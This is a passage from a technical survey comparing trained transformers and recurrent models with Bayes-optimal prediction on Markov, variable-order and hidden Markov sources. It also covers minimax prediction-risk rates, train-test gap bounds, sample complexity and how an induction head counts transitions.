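For order 1, Bondaschi and colleagues proved that a simplified Mamba can reproduce add-α smoothing exactly, with zero gap to Bayes. At each token, the convolution identifies the latest transition and the update adds one to its count. A decay factor of 1 preserves old counts. The model then looks up the current token's row of counts, and the output layer adds α to each count and divides by the total. This division replaces the standard model's softmax. Trained models had the same features, including decay factors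 close to 1.

The fixed-size state becomes a limitation at higher orders. A second theorem shows that, on random two-token sources, recurrent models of any depth need memory that grows at least in proportion to $2^k$ to stay close to add-1 smoothing. This makes sense because the state must hold counts for every context that might recur, whereas a transformer can access the earlier tokens directly.

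In another experiment, a special token appeared with probability 0.01 and marked the start of a new chain, which made the old counts useless. The best strategy is then to discard all counts when it appears. The trained Mamba did this by setting its decay factor to zero at that token and to one everywhere else.

### Contexts that inform each other

Independent rows are convenient, but they ignore the similarity between related contexts in real sequences. In ordinary text, what follows "in the old" is similar to what follows "the old". *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* represents this with a hierarchical Dirichlet prior. The experimenter first draws a base distribution over tokens, then a row for each one-token context centred on the base, then a row for each two-token context centred on the row of its last token, and so on up to order k. A parameter η at each level sets how tightly the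 rows for longer contexts cluster around the row for the shorter one.

If the parent row were known, prediction would be easy. The Bayes predictor would add η times the parent's probability to each count:

$$\frac{n_a+\eta\,p_{\text{parent}}(a)}{n+\eta}.$$

Suppose η = 4, the parent gives 0 a probability of 0.9, and the full context has occurred once, followed by a 1. The predicted probability of 0 is then 3.6/5 = 0.72, compared with 0.33 under add-1 smoothing, which ignores the parent. In practice, the predictor also has to infer the parent from all the contexts that end in the same tokens. Those rows are uncertain too, so the posterior mean has no simple closed form. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* reports that trained transformers match or outperform classical count-based methods in such settings. Those methods aren't the Bayes predictor for the hierarchical prior, so a model can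 outperform all of them and still have a higher cross-entropy than the Bayes predictor.

The order may also be unknown. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) considers training sequences from chains of different orders, where the Bayes predictor needs the counts for each candidate order and a posterior over the orders. For the twelve-token sequence above, suppose that orders 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, all rows have uniform priors and the first token is given. Averaged over possible rows, the other eleven tokens have a probability of $2.20\times10^{-6}$ under order 1 and $1.85\times10^{-6}$ under order 0, so the posterior probability of order 1 is 54%. The sequence ends in a, after which b has a probability of 0.50 under order 1 and 0.36 under order 0. The Bayes predictor weights these by the posterior and gives b a probability of 0.43.

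This small calculation is a special case of context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression. It applies to variable-order sources, in which the number of relevant tokens depends on what those tokens are. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) represents such a source as a tree: reading backwards from the current position, one follows the branch for each token until reaching a leaf, and the leaf has the transition row. The prior says that each node stops growing with probability λ and otherwise splits into one branch per token, up to a maximum depth D. There are far too many trees to list when D is large, but a recursion adds them all up. For each context s shorter than D,

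$$p^w_s = \lambda\,p^e_s + (1-\lambda)\prod_{a}p^w_{as},$$

where $p^e_s$ is the average probability that a single row, drawn from the Dirichlet prior, gives to everything that followed s, and as is s with one older token in front. At depth D, $p^w_s=p^e_s$.

Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *Transformers Learn Variable-order Markov Chains in-Context*, credit *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) with the theorem that this recursion gives exactly the Bayes predictor's sequence probability. They prove that the next-token prediction is a weighted average of D + 1 add-α estimates, one for each context length from 0 to D. The weights depend on how well each length fits the sequence so far.

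Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from 20,000 random trees over three tokens, with depths up to 5, and tested them on 8,192 new trees. Transformers with two or more layers closely tracked context-tree weighting, but one-layer transformers did not. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a classic method for count-based language models, did clearly worse. Once a long context has occurred more than a few times, Kneser–Ney relies almost entirely on that context's own counts, even if a shorter context would be enough and has much more data. A second compression method that does the same performed about as badly, which supports their view that the fixed order caused the poor results, rather than the details of either algorithm.

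### Measuring the gap when the structure is hidden

Feder and Urbanke built sources in which observations in one context help prediction in another, computed the Bayes predictor for each source, and compared it with trained transformers on the same sequences. They drew most rows by multiplying L uniformly random probability vectors entry by entry and rescaling. With L = 0 the row is uniform, and larger values of L concentrate the probability on fewer tokens. The transformers ranged from two layers and 117,000 parameters to eight layers and 26 million parameters, and were trained on between 1.3 and 25.6 million sequences.

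| Source | Tokens | What all sequences share | Largest model tested | Gap to Bayes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | prior on the bias | 2 layers | within 0.002 in total over 256 predictions |
| Pairs of independent chains, fixed labels | 64 | which label means which pair | 4 layers | 0.001–0.006 after 1,024 tokens |
| Pairs of independent chains, new labels each time | 16 | only that tokens are pairs | 8 layers | 0.002 after 1,024 tokens |
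| Independent rows with a common L | 64 | the prior on the rows | 4 layers | up to 0.028 after 1,024 tokens |
| Rows that all reshape one unknown base distribution | 64 | that a common base exists | 8 layers | 0.001–0.004 after 1,024 tokens |
| Equal mixture of the three 64-token families | 64 | the three families | 4 layers | 0.003 and 0.005 after 4 tokens |

The coin experiment shows how much a prior that matches the test coins lowers the loss. One model was trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with biases spread uniformly. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the corresponding Bayes predictors was 2.290 bits.

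In the hardest case, each token pairs a value that has two possibilities with one that has eight, and the assignment of pairs to labels changes with every sequence. To predict well, a model has to work out from the sequence which labels belong together. The Bayes predictor does this by averaging over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments. Excess losses after 1,024 tokens, in bits, were:

| Predictor | Training sequences | Run 1 | Run 2 |
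|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes predictor | – | 0.038 | – |
| Bayes predictor that ignores the pair structure | – | 0.124 | – |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |

All of these models are within 0.15 bits of the entropy rate, but it is hard to tell from that alone whether they are good. Comparing them with the two Bayes predictors makes this clearer. The two-layer models do about as well as the predictor that treats the 16 labels as one unstructured chain, while the eight-layer models come within about 0.002 bits of the other predictor. Training the two-layer models four times as long barely helped, which suggests that their size was the limit. Excess loss differs by a factor of two between the four-layer runs, so a single run would have been unreliable.

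Most of the difference between the references comes from their number of parameters. Sixteen independent rows have 240 free parameters, while the two small chains have only 58. The approximation from independent rows gives 0.041 bits for 58 parameters, close to the measured 0.038. For 240 parameters it gives 0.169 bits, well above the measured 0.124, because many transitions have occurred rarely or never after 1,024 tokens.

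The Bayes predictor's total loss over the sequence is 27.5 bits higher because it isn't given the label assignment. This is just below the maximum possible increase of 27.95 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of assignments. Almost all of the extra loss comes early in the sequence, and by the end it is 0.0005 bits per token. The eight-layer models' gap was largest between the early tokens and the end, at 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens. An average over the whole sequence, or a test at only the last position, would not have shown this peak.

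For the sources with a common base distribution, calculating the reference requires a sum over base distributions that is too large to compute exactly on long sequences, so Feder and Urbanke estimated it by random sampling. They kept the numerical error below 1/300 of a bit and reported it separately from the variation between test sequences.

### Four tests beyond the learning curve

A model might match the Bayes predictor's average loss using a different method. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how the Bayes predictor would respond in four further situations, some outside the training family, and then tested transformers with fixed weights in those situations.

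The first test is the permuted-label test described earlier, where the predicted limit was 2.237 bits for rows with L = 4. The two-layer transformer's loss was 2.309 bits, above the limit mainly because the sequence was finite, since the Bayes predictor had not reached the limit after 1,024 tokens either. Four-layer models reached 2.300 and 2.305 bits. With L = 1, the predicted limit was 0.966 bits, the transformer reached 1.040, and the Bayes predictor reached 1.039.

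The second test replaced the transition matrix of one value, or of both, after 256 tokens. KL divergence adds up over independent components, so two new matrices should raise the Bayes predictor's loss exactly twice as much as one. After 1,024 tokens, one new matrix had raised the transformer's loss by 0.173 bits and two by 0.350. Any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so it is only weak evidence for Bayesian prediction. The match between the loss curves before and after the change is stronger evidence.

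The third test covered only positions where the current token appeared for the first time, so its row had no counts yet. If all rows share an unknown base distribution, counts from other rows still help predict the next token. After 64 tokens with L = 1, the Bayes predictor was 0.799 bits better than a uniform prediction, and the eight-layer transformer was 0.793 bits better. If the rows share no unknown base, a uniform prediction is the best available, and a transformer trained on such sources came within about 0.0005 bits of it. A predictor based on overall token counts was 0.337 bits worse than uniform there, because it relied on a pattern that the source did not have.

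The fourth test used a second transformer, trained on sequences with the tokens shuffled after the first position. It could learn token frequencies but not which token tends to follow which. With L = 3, after 64 tokens, the transformer trained on unshuffled sequences had a loss 0.263 bits lower than the second transformer's. The Bayes predictor's loss was 0.262 bits lower than that of a version restricted to frequencies. With L = 0 all rows are identical, so looking for transitions can only increase the loss. After 32 tokens, the increase was 0.031 bits for the Bayes predictor and 0.061 to 0.067 bits for the transformers.

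These tests are demanding, but they use small models and synthetic sources. Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior.

### When the reference has the wrong prior

When a model appears to do better than the Bayes predictor, the predictor usually had the wrong prior. The eight-layer models above have a third of the excess loss of the Bayes predictor that ignores the pair structure, so they would appear to beat the theoretical optimum if that predictor were the only reference. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they trained and tested transformers on variable-order sources outside the prior of context-tree weighting. The transformers did significantly better than context-tree weighting, which is optimal only for the kind of source it assumes.

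A coin shows the effect with exact numbers. The Bayes predictor for biases of 0.2 and 0.8 can't represent a coin with a bias of 0.4. As evidence accumulates it settles on 0.2, the closer of its two options, and its excess loss approaches

$$0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.151\ \text{bits}.$$

The transformer trained on the same two biases had an excess loss of 0.130 bits on this coin after 256 tosses. It beat its own Bayes predictor, probably because it imitated that predictor imperfectly on mixtures of 0s and 1s that were rare in training. The Bayes predictor for uniformly distributed biases has an excess loss of only 0.0028 bits on the same coin. When the bias instead jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the transformer was at one point 0.174 bits ahead of its Bayes predictor, but it was 0.031 bits behind by toss 256. On sources outside the prior, whether a model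 beats its Bayes predictor does not measure how well it has learned.

A mismatched reference can also make a good model look bad. Edelman and colleagues include a distribution over chains for which the unigram predictor is Bayes-optimal. A model trained on this distribution that ignores context has learned the right strategy, but an experimenter who expected it to count transitions would wrongly conclude that training had failed.

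## How many tokens a small gap requires

A model needs enough examples of what follows each context to match the rows of the transition matrix. Under the earlier approximation for independent rows, the excess loss after n tokens is about $S^k(S-1)/(2n)$ nats, which is the number of free parameters divided by 2n.

With S = 10 and k = 3 there are 1,000 contexts with nine free probabilities each, or 9,000 parameters. Reaching a gap of 0.01 nats therefore takes 9,000/0.02 = 450,000 tokens, in which each context occurs about 450 times on average.

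| Alphabet size S | Order k | Free parameters | Tokens for a gap of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 3 | 9,000 | 450,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 million | 450 million |
| 50,000 | 1 | 2.5 billion | 125 billion |
| 50,000 | 2 | 125 trillion | 6 quadrillion |

Halving the gap requires twice as many tokens, and each additional token of context requires about S times as many. For a model trained on one fixed source, n is the total number of training tokens. When every sequence has a new source, the model can estimate that source's transition probabilities only from the current sequence, so the third source in the table would need a sequence of 450,000 tokens.

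The formula gives the gap for the prediction after the last token. The average gap over all positions is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. For the source with 9,000 parameters, that average falls to 0.01 nats only after more than two million tokens.

The approximation also relies on each context occurring close to its expected number of times. This is reasonable if the source mixes fast, meaning that its state soon becomes nearly independent of where it started. In a slowly mixing source, the number of times a context occurs can vary greatly from one sequence to the next.

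### The worst case over all sources

Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, study what a predictor can guarantee without any assumption about mixing. The predictor sees n tokens from a stationary chain and has to give probabilities for the next one. For order 1, the prediction risk is

$$\text{Risk}_n = \min_q\,\max_P\ \mathbb{E}\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid X_n)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)\big),$$

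which is the expected excess loss at position n + 1 for the best predictor on the chain that is worst for it. Redundancy is the corresponding quantity for the whole sequence. It adds up the excess losses at all positions before taking the worst chain, and in data compression it is the number of extra nats that a code needs because its designer did not know the source.

Up to constant factors, the prediction risk is

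$$\frac{\ln\ln n}{n}\ \ (S=2,\ k=1),\qquad \frac{S^2}{n}\ln\frac{n}{S^2}\ \ (S\ge 3,\ k=1),\qquad \frac{S^{k+1}}{n}\ln\frac{n}{S^{k+1}}\ \ (k\ge 2),$$

provided that n is large compared with the number of parameters. Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues proved the first rate in *Learning Markov Distributions* (2016). Han, Jana and Wu continued from there and from *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) by Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati, and proved the other two. The third rate holds even for two tokens, so the small ln ln n factor is peculiar to two-token chains of order 1.

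These rates agree with the parameter count except for the logarithms, which still matter in practice. If the unknown constant in the third rate were 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 nats with S = 10 and k = 3 would take about 6.5 million tokens, or 14 times the earlier estimate. For a small gap ε, the number of tokens required grows roughly as $(S^{k+1}/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

### The averaged add-one predictor

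The upper bound for order 1 comes from a simple predictor. For every length t from 1 to n, it counts the transitions in the last t tokens only, adds one to each count and turns the counts into probabilities. It then averages the n predictions. This design makes the proof short, although most of the n predictions ignore some of the data.

KL divergence is convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the n separate losses. Because the chain has order 1, the true row depends only on the last token, which all n predictions use. And because the chain is stationary, the last t tokens of a sequence have the same statistics as its first t tokens. The prediction from the last t tokens therefore has the same expected excess loss as an ordinary add-one predictor at position t + 1. Added up over t, these are the excess losses of one add-one predictor working through the sequence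 from the start, and their sum is at most its redundancy. So

$$\text{Risk}_n \le \frac{\text{redundancy over } n+1 \text{ tokens}}{n}.$$

Neither this argument nor the bound on redundancy requires fast mixing. As Han and Wu explain in *Next-symbol Prediction from Compression*, a tutorial on this theory, a count-based predictor that adds ½ to each count assigns every sequence nearly as much probability as the best-fitting chain does. The difference in log-probability is at most about $\tfrac{S-1}{2}\ln n$ for each row of the transition matrix. This bound holds for every sequence, so it doesn't depend on how often a slowly mixing source produces difficult ones.

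Tatwawadi, Jiao and Weissman (2018), in *Minimax redundancy for Markov chains with large state space*, bound the redundancy with explicit constants. For order 1 it is at most

$$\frac{2S^2}{n}\log_2\!\Big(\frac{n}{S^2}+1\Big)+\frac{S^2}{n}+\frac{\log_2 S+3}{n}\ \text{bits per token}.$$

Together with the argument above, this guarantees that after about 154,000 tokens, some predictor is within 0.01 nats of the entropy rate on every stationary order-1 chain with a ten-token vocabulary. The estimate from the parameter count is 4,500 tokens. Some of the difference comes from loose constants, since the leading terms of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about eight.

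### How slow mixing adds the logarithm

Han, Jana and Wu prove that the logarithm is unavoidable by using a chain that rarely leaves one of its tokens. In a three-token version with tokens a, b and c, the chain leaves a with probability 1/n per step and returns to a from b or c with the same probability. The transition probabilities between b and c are unknown, and the predictor has to learn them.

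In about 18% of sequences of length n, the chain starts in state a, leaves once and doesn't come back. The departure is equally likely at any time, so the number m of tokens that carry information about b and c is roughly uniform between 1 and n. The excess loss is proportional to 1/m. The average of 1/m over m from 1 to n is about (ln n)/n, or 9.8/n for n = 10,000. Most of this comes from sequences in which the chain left state a shortly before the end, so the predictor must predict from b or c with almost no data.

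With only two tokens, there is nothing to learn after the chain leaves a except how long it will stay away. The difficult sequences are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, or the reverse. If the probability of a switch is 1/n and the second run has lasted t steps, add-one smoothing still gives a probability of about 1/t to switching back. The wasted probability adds up to a loss proportional to (ln n)/n. The predictor of Falahatgar and colleagues adds a smaller constant α to the counts on these sequences. But if α is too small, the rare switch back becomes very expensive when it happens. The two costs together are proportional to

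$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\alpha\ln n}{n},$$

and α = 1/ln n brings this down to the order of (ln ln n)/n. On all other sequences the predictor adds one as usual.

The worst chain changes with n, because its switching probability is 1/n. For any fixed chain in which every transition is possible, a long enough sequence contains many switches, and the excess loss falls as the parameter count divided by 2n. The logarithm therefore matters for sequences that are short relative to the mixing time.

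Slow chains also show that a model can predict well without having learned the source. If a two-token chain switches with probability 0.001 at each step, 37% of its 1,000-token sequences contain no switch. Nobody could estimate the switching probability accurately from such a sequence, but predicting that the next token will repeat the last one is almost optimal.

### When a spectral gap removes the logarithm

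The spectral gap measures how quickly the effect of a chain's starting token fades. Han, Jana and Wu define it for reversible chains, whose sequences have the same statistics when read backwards. The transition matrix of such a chain has real eigenvalues, the largest of which is 1, and the gap γ is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the others. A two-token chain that moves from 0 to 1 with probability u and from 1 to 0 with probability v has only one other eigenvalue, 1 − u − v. In the running example this is −0.3, so γ = 0.7, and each step multiplies the difference from the stationary distribution by −0.3. A chain that switches token with probability 0.99 at each step has a gap of 0.02, because it alternates so regularly that the starting token still helps predict the current one many steps later.

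For two-token chains with a gap of at least γ, the prediction risk is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{n}\max\Big\{1,\ \ln\ln\min\big(n,\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big)\Big\}.$$

The rate is therefore 1/n again if the gap stays above a fixed value as n grows. The penalty for a small gap is mild, a factor of 1.9 at γ = 0.001.

Researchers know less about larger alphabets. Han and Wu give a weaker sufficient condition than the original from 2021. If S is at least of order ln n · ln ln n and γ is at least of order (ln n)²/S, then plain add-one smoothing has a risk of order S²/n, without averaging over lengths. The improvement uses a sharper result by Mourtada (2025) on the error of smoothed counts. If the unstated constants are 1 and n is a million, a chain with 1,000 tokens meets the condition if its gap is at least 0.19. A ten-token chain can't meet it, since the gap is never above 1. For small alphabets,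 the approximation from counts is a better guide.

Fast mixing removes the logarithm only at the last position. For chains with a constant gap, the redundancy is still of order $S^2\ln(n/S^2)$, because the predictor has little data early in every sequence. Tatwawadi and colleagues show that even slight dependence between tokens can greatly increase the number needed for learning. For independent tokens, the average excess loss becomes small once n is well above S. Once the family includes chains whose relaxation time, 1/γ, is slightly above $1+2/\sqrt S$, the required number of tokens is of order S². With an alphabet of 10,000 tokens, a relaxation time just above 1.02 raises the requirement from the order of 10,000 tokens to the order of 100 million.

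A long memory is not expensive in itself. Han and Wu also describe later results for hidden Markov sources, in which an unobserved chain with h states emits the visible tokens. The next token can then depend on the entire past, but the prediction risk is only of order

$$\frac{h^2}{n}\ln\frac{n}{h^2}+\frac{hS}{n}\ln\frac{n}{hS}.$$

With h = S = 10, such a source has 180 free parameters, fewer than an order-2 source on the same alphabet. Treating it as a Markov source of ever higher order would converge far more slowly, with an error that shrinks only like 1/ln n. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can come close to the optimal risk when h or S is large.

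### Models that share parameters between contexts

The factor $S^k$ arises because every context can have its own unrelated row. Neural networks use the same weights for all contexts, so they can need fewer tokens when the source has suitable structure. For example, suppose a model scores each possible next token by adding k learned contributions, one for each of the previous k tokens. It has at most kS² weights. With S = 10, that is 300 weights instead of 9,000 table parameters for k = 3, and 1,000 instead of 90 billion for k = 10. If the source has this form, the parameter count suggests that 50,000 tokens are enough for a gap of 0.01 nats at order 10.

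Yüksel and Flammarion (2025) generalize this argument in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*. They consider a model that minimizes the cross-entropy on training sequences from an order-k Markov chain. They assume that the scores before the softmax are bounded, which rules out probabilities of zero, and Lipschitz, which limits how quickly they can change. The error then depends on the statistical complexity of the class of models, roughly how many meaningfully different predictors it contains. That complexity need not grow exponentially with k, although it does for estimators that keep a separate table row for every context.

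Their bounds also depend on the number of tokens, not just the number of sequences. Under a bound based only on the number of sequences, 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens each would count as 1,000 observations, the same as 1,000 shorter sequences.

In their analysis, the in-sample error (on the training sequences) decreases at the optimal rate in the number of tokens, while the out-of-sample error (on new sequences) has an additional term that depends on mixing. Han, Jana and Wu need no mixing condition because their predictor only has to continue the sequence it has already seen. A trained model has to predict new sequences, which may start in a different state.

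Suppose the training data are one sequence of 1,000 zeros from the chain that switches with probability 0.001. Add-one smoothing predicts a switch with probability 1/1,001, which is nearly perfect for continuing that sequence. But half of all new sequences start with a 1, and the training data contain no examples of what follows a 1. If the model predicts 0.5 after a 1, its excess loss is 0.685 nats each time. More independent training sequences would help, because some would start with a 1.

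It is still an open question whether a result of this kind can hold without mixing. Yüksel and Flammarion discuss the possibility, and Yüksel describes their condition, "rephrasability", as a looser version of mixing. Han and Wu comment that the bound still relies implicitly on mixing and that it is unclear whether similar guarantees hold without it.

### The train-test gap is not the excess loss

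Many theoretical results on next-token prediction bound the train-test gap, the difference between a model's loss on new sequences and its loss on the training data. The excess loss is the difference between its loss on new sequences and the entropy rate. Write $\hat L$ for the training loss, $L$ for the expected loss on new sequences, $\hat w$ for the trained model and $w^*$ for the best model in the class. Averaged over training sets, $\hat L(w^*)$ equals $L(w^*)$, so the expected excess loss is the expected value of

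$$\underbrace{L(\hat w)-\hat L(\hat w)}_{\text{train-test gap}}\;+\;\underbrace{\hat L(\hat w)-\hat L(w^*)}_{\text{fit to the training data}}\;+\;\underbrace{L(w^*)-H_k}_{\text{limit of the model class}}.$$

The second term is zero or negative if training finds the minimum of the training loss, but it can be positive if training stops too early.

For example, when a lookup table with 9,000 parameters is fitted to 450,000 tokens from the source, its training loss is about 0.01 nats below the entropy rate, because the table also fits chance patterns in the data. Its loss on new sequences is about 0.01 nats above the entropy rate. The train-test gap is therefore 0.02 nats, the second term is −0.01, and the third is zero because a table can represent any row of transition probabilities.

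With a restricted model, the third term can dominate. For example, suppose a source over the tokens 0 and 1 produces 0 with probability 0.8 if the previous two tokens are equal, and with probability 0.2 if they differ. Its entropy rate is 0.500 nats. A model that adds up separate contributions from the two previous tokens can't express this rule, because neither token alone carries any information about the next. The best such model always gives each token probability 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats. With enough data, its training and test losses nearly match, but its excess loss remains at 0.193 nats.

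*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) studies the case where the source is outside the model class. It derives matching upper and lower bounds on how the approximation and estimation errors depend on sequence length. In this case, a bound on the estimation error alone can't show that a model is near the entropy rate.

### Putting numbers into a train-test bound

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, bound the train-test gap for order-k sources, and they explicitly allow sources outside the model class. In the notation used here, the expected gap is at most

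$$\big(2B(1+2k)+\ln S\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, I}{2n}}.$$

- **n** is the total number of training tokens, over all sequences.
- **I** is the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights, in nats. It is zero for a model that ignores its data and large for one that memorizes them.
- **τ** grows with the mixing time. It equals 4 for independent tokens, its smallest possible value, and 5.9 for the running example.
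- **B** is the largest absolute score that the model can give before the softmax.
- **k** appears because each token affects several predictions. Changing one token can change the loss at its own position by up to 2B + ln S, and the loss at each of the next k positions by up to 4B.

The table below applies the bound to three cases. In the first two, each parameter adds about half the logarithm of the number of observations per row to the information term, which is roughly the precision the data support. The third uses the alphabet and context length from an experiment by Kavian and colleagues. Its other values are generous guesses, including an information term equivalent to one bit for each of a million weights.

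| | Running example | S = 10, order 3 | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length k | 1 | 3 | 128 |
| Alphabet size S | 2 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Largest score B | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixing term τ | 5.9 | 10 | 4 |
| Information I (nats) | 14 | 27,000 | 700,000 |
| Training tokens n | 1 million | 450,000 | 1 billion |
| Bound on the train-test gap (nats) | 0.08 | 40 | 193 |
| Largest possible loss on one token (nats) | 4.7 | 12.3 | 29 |

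Only the first bound is informative. The other two exceed the largest loss the model could have on any token, so they hold for every model with such scores. Even in the first case, the actual gap for a fitted table is far below the bound, at about 0.000002 nats. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the actual gap in proportion to 1/n, so the bound becomes looser relative to the gap as the amount of data grows. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 nats in the second case, the formula would require almost 30 trillion tokens.

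A refinement by Kavian and colleagues replaces the first factor with 2B + ln S and measures the mixing of whole contexts instead of single tokens. On the running example, this lowers the bound from 0.08 to 0.03 nats, which is less than the 0.047 nats gained by using context. Slower mixing offsets part of the benefit. Because neighbouring contexts overlap, a chain of contexts needs at least k steps to become independent of its starting point, and the new mixing term is at least 4k. With a mixing term of 20, the bound in the second case falls from 40 to 9.5 nats, which is still about four times the loss of a uniform guess.

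Another difficulty is that the information term can be infinite for a deterministic training procedure with real-valued weights. Kavian and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that uses the information in a compressed copy of the model and adds a term for the compression error. Applied to two simple architectures, the bound grows with the cube of the context length for a linear model and with the square for a single attention layer. These results have no exponential dependence on k, but they replace cross-entropy with a margin loss, the share of positions at which the true token's predicted probability does not exceed that of every alternative by a set factor. A perfect model often fails this test on a source with random tokens. After a 0 in the running example, for instance, both tokens have a probability of 0.5, so neither can exceed the other by the required factor.

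*On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* instead analyzes multi-layer transformers using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Its result also concerns generalization from the training data, so it does not establish how close the cross-entropy of the best transformer in the class is to the entropy rate.

### Longer contexts on stories and sensor data

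Kavian and colleagues also tested whether longer contexts widen the train-test gap in practice. They trained six-layer transformers on part of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with context lengths from 2 to 128 tokens. They trained each model from scratch for the same number of steps. The training loss fell substantially as the context grew. The test loss fell less and levelled off at the longer contexts, so the gap widened.

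The second experiment used ETTh2, a series of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. Two-layer attention models learned to predict the next level of one variable, whose range was divided into 20 levels. Averaged over five runs, the test loss fell from about 0.82 with two hours of context to about 0.73 with 32 hours, then rose slightly. The train-test gap grew from about 0.07 to about 0.17 over the full range of context lengths. A separate analysis found no statistically supported benefit from more than about 24 hours of history, which is plausible for data with a daily cycle.

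A wider gap therefore doesn't mean worse predictions. As the context grew from 2 to 32 hours, the gap between the ETTh2 models' training loss and their loss on new data widened, but they predicted new data better. The bound also increases with context length, which is consistent with the experiments, but Kavian and colleagues don't present them as a test of its exact form. The experiments also can't show how much of the remaining 0.73 is avoidable, because the entropy rate of the series is unknown.

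### A guarantee that is exponential in the context length

*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the distance between a trained transformer's predictions and the true next-token probabilities, including the error from the limits of the architecture. The sources can have unlimited memory, but the transformer sees only the last M tokens. For hidden Markov sources, the bound adds up four sources of error: ignoring older tokens, rounding continuous observations, training on a finite number of sequences, and imperfections in the architecture and training.

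The price is a very large training set. If every token has a probability of at least q at every step, the theorem requires at least

$$8\,q^{-M}\Big(M\ln S+\ln\frac{3}{\eta}\Big)$$

training sequences, where η is the accepted probability of failure. Since q can't be larger than 1/S, the number grows at least as fast as $S^M$. With S = 10, M = 3 and η = 0.05, the minimum is 88,000 sequences, each of which provides a single next token to learn from. With M = 10 it is 2.2 trillion.

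Meeting this minimum is not enough for a small error. The theorem measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. An excess loss of 0.01 nats corresponds to an average distance of at most 0.07. With S = 10 and M = 3, the finite-sample part of the bound falls to 0.07 at about 210 million sequences, compared with the 450,000 tokens derived from the parameter count.

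The exponential growth comes from treating every window of M tokens as a separate case. The proof requires enough examples of each window to estimate its next-token distribution, and its transformer then works as a lookup table. Yüksel and Flammarion avoid this by measuring the complexity of the model class. The two results are compatible because sharing weights helps only if the rows are related in a way the model can represent. On a source with $S^k$ unrelated rows, the lower bound of Han, Jana and Wu applies to both transformers and lookup tables.

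Akman and colleagues also define "excess loss" differently, subtracting the entropy of the next tokens observed in the training set rather than the entropy rate of the source. By this definition, a lookup table that reproduces the training frequencies exactly has zero excess loss. But for the source with 9,000 parameters and 450,000 training tokens, the table's loss on new sequences would be about 0.01 nats above the entropy rate.

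## Checking that the architecture can compute the optimal predictor

More data and longer training can't close a gap if no setting of the network's weights produces the optimal predictions. For example, a model that adds separate contributions from the two previous tokens can be unable to get its cross-entropy below 0.693 nats on a source with an entropy rate of 0.500 nats. An experimenter who finds a gap therefore needs to know what the architecture can compute before looking for faults in the data or the training.

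For one fixed source, whether the architecture can compute the optimal predictor depends mostly on its size. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, proved that a one-layer transformer can store arbitrary next-token distributions for N different prefixes if it has on the order of NS parameters, and that it cannot with fewer than N(S − 1). A model that reads exactly k tokens of an order-k source has $S^k$ prefixes to store, so the number of weights it needs is within a constant factor of the source's number of free parameters. They also trained transformers of roughly the minimum size until the loss reached the entropy of the training data.

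When every sequence has a new source, stored rows are useless and the network has to work from the sequence itself. Its target is the conditional k-gram model. This predictor finds the earlier positions that follow the same k tokens as the next position does, and uses the share of each token at those positions as its probability. (With independent Dirichlet rows, the Bayes predictor only adds a constant to each count.)

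### The induction head on a short sequence

If the source has order 1, two attention layers are enough to count what followed each `a` in the earlier sequence `a b a c a b b a a b c a`.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | a | c | a | b | b | a | a | b | c | a |
| Copied from the position before | – | a | b | a | c | a | b | b | a | a | b | c |
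| Copy equals the last token, a | | yes | | yes | | yes | | | yes | yes | | |

In the first layer, each position puts all its attention on the position before it and copies that token into its own vector. Every vector then holds a token and its predecessor. In the second layer, the last position compares its token, a, with the predecessor stored at each position. Five positions match. The tokens there are b, c, b, a and b, and their average gives probabilities of 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, which are the raw frequencies after a. Researchers call the matching step an induction head. (A head is one attention computation, and a layer can run several side by side.)

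Softmax gives every position some weight, so attention can't be limited entirely to the matching positions. If a match raises the attention score by β, a matching position gets $e^\beta$ times the weight of a non-matching one. With β = 5, the five matches above share 99% of the weight. If only one of 1,000 positions matched, it would get just 13% with the same β, and reaching 99% would require a β of about 11.5.

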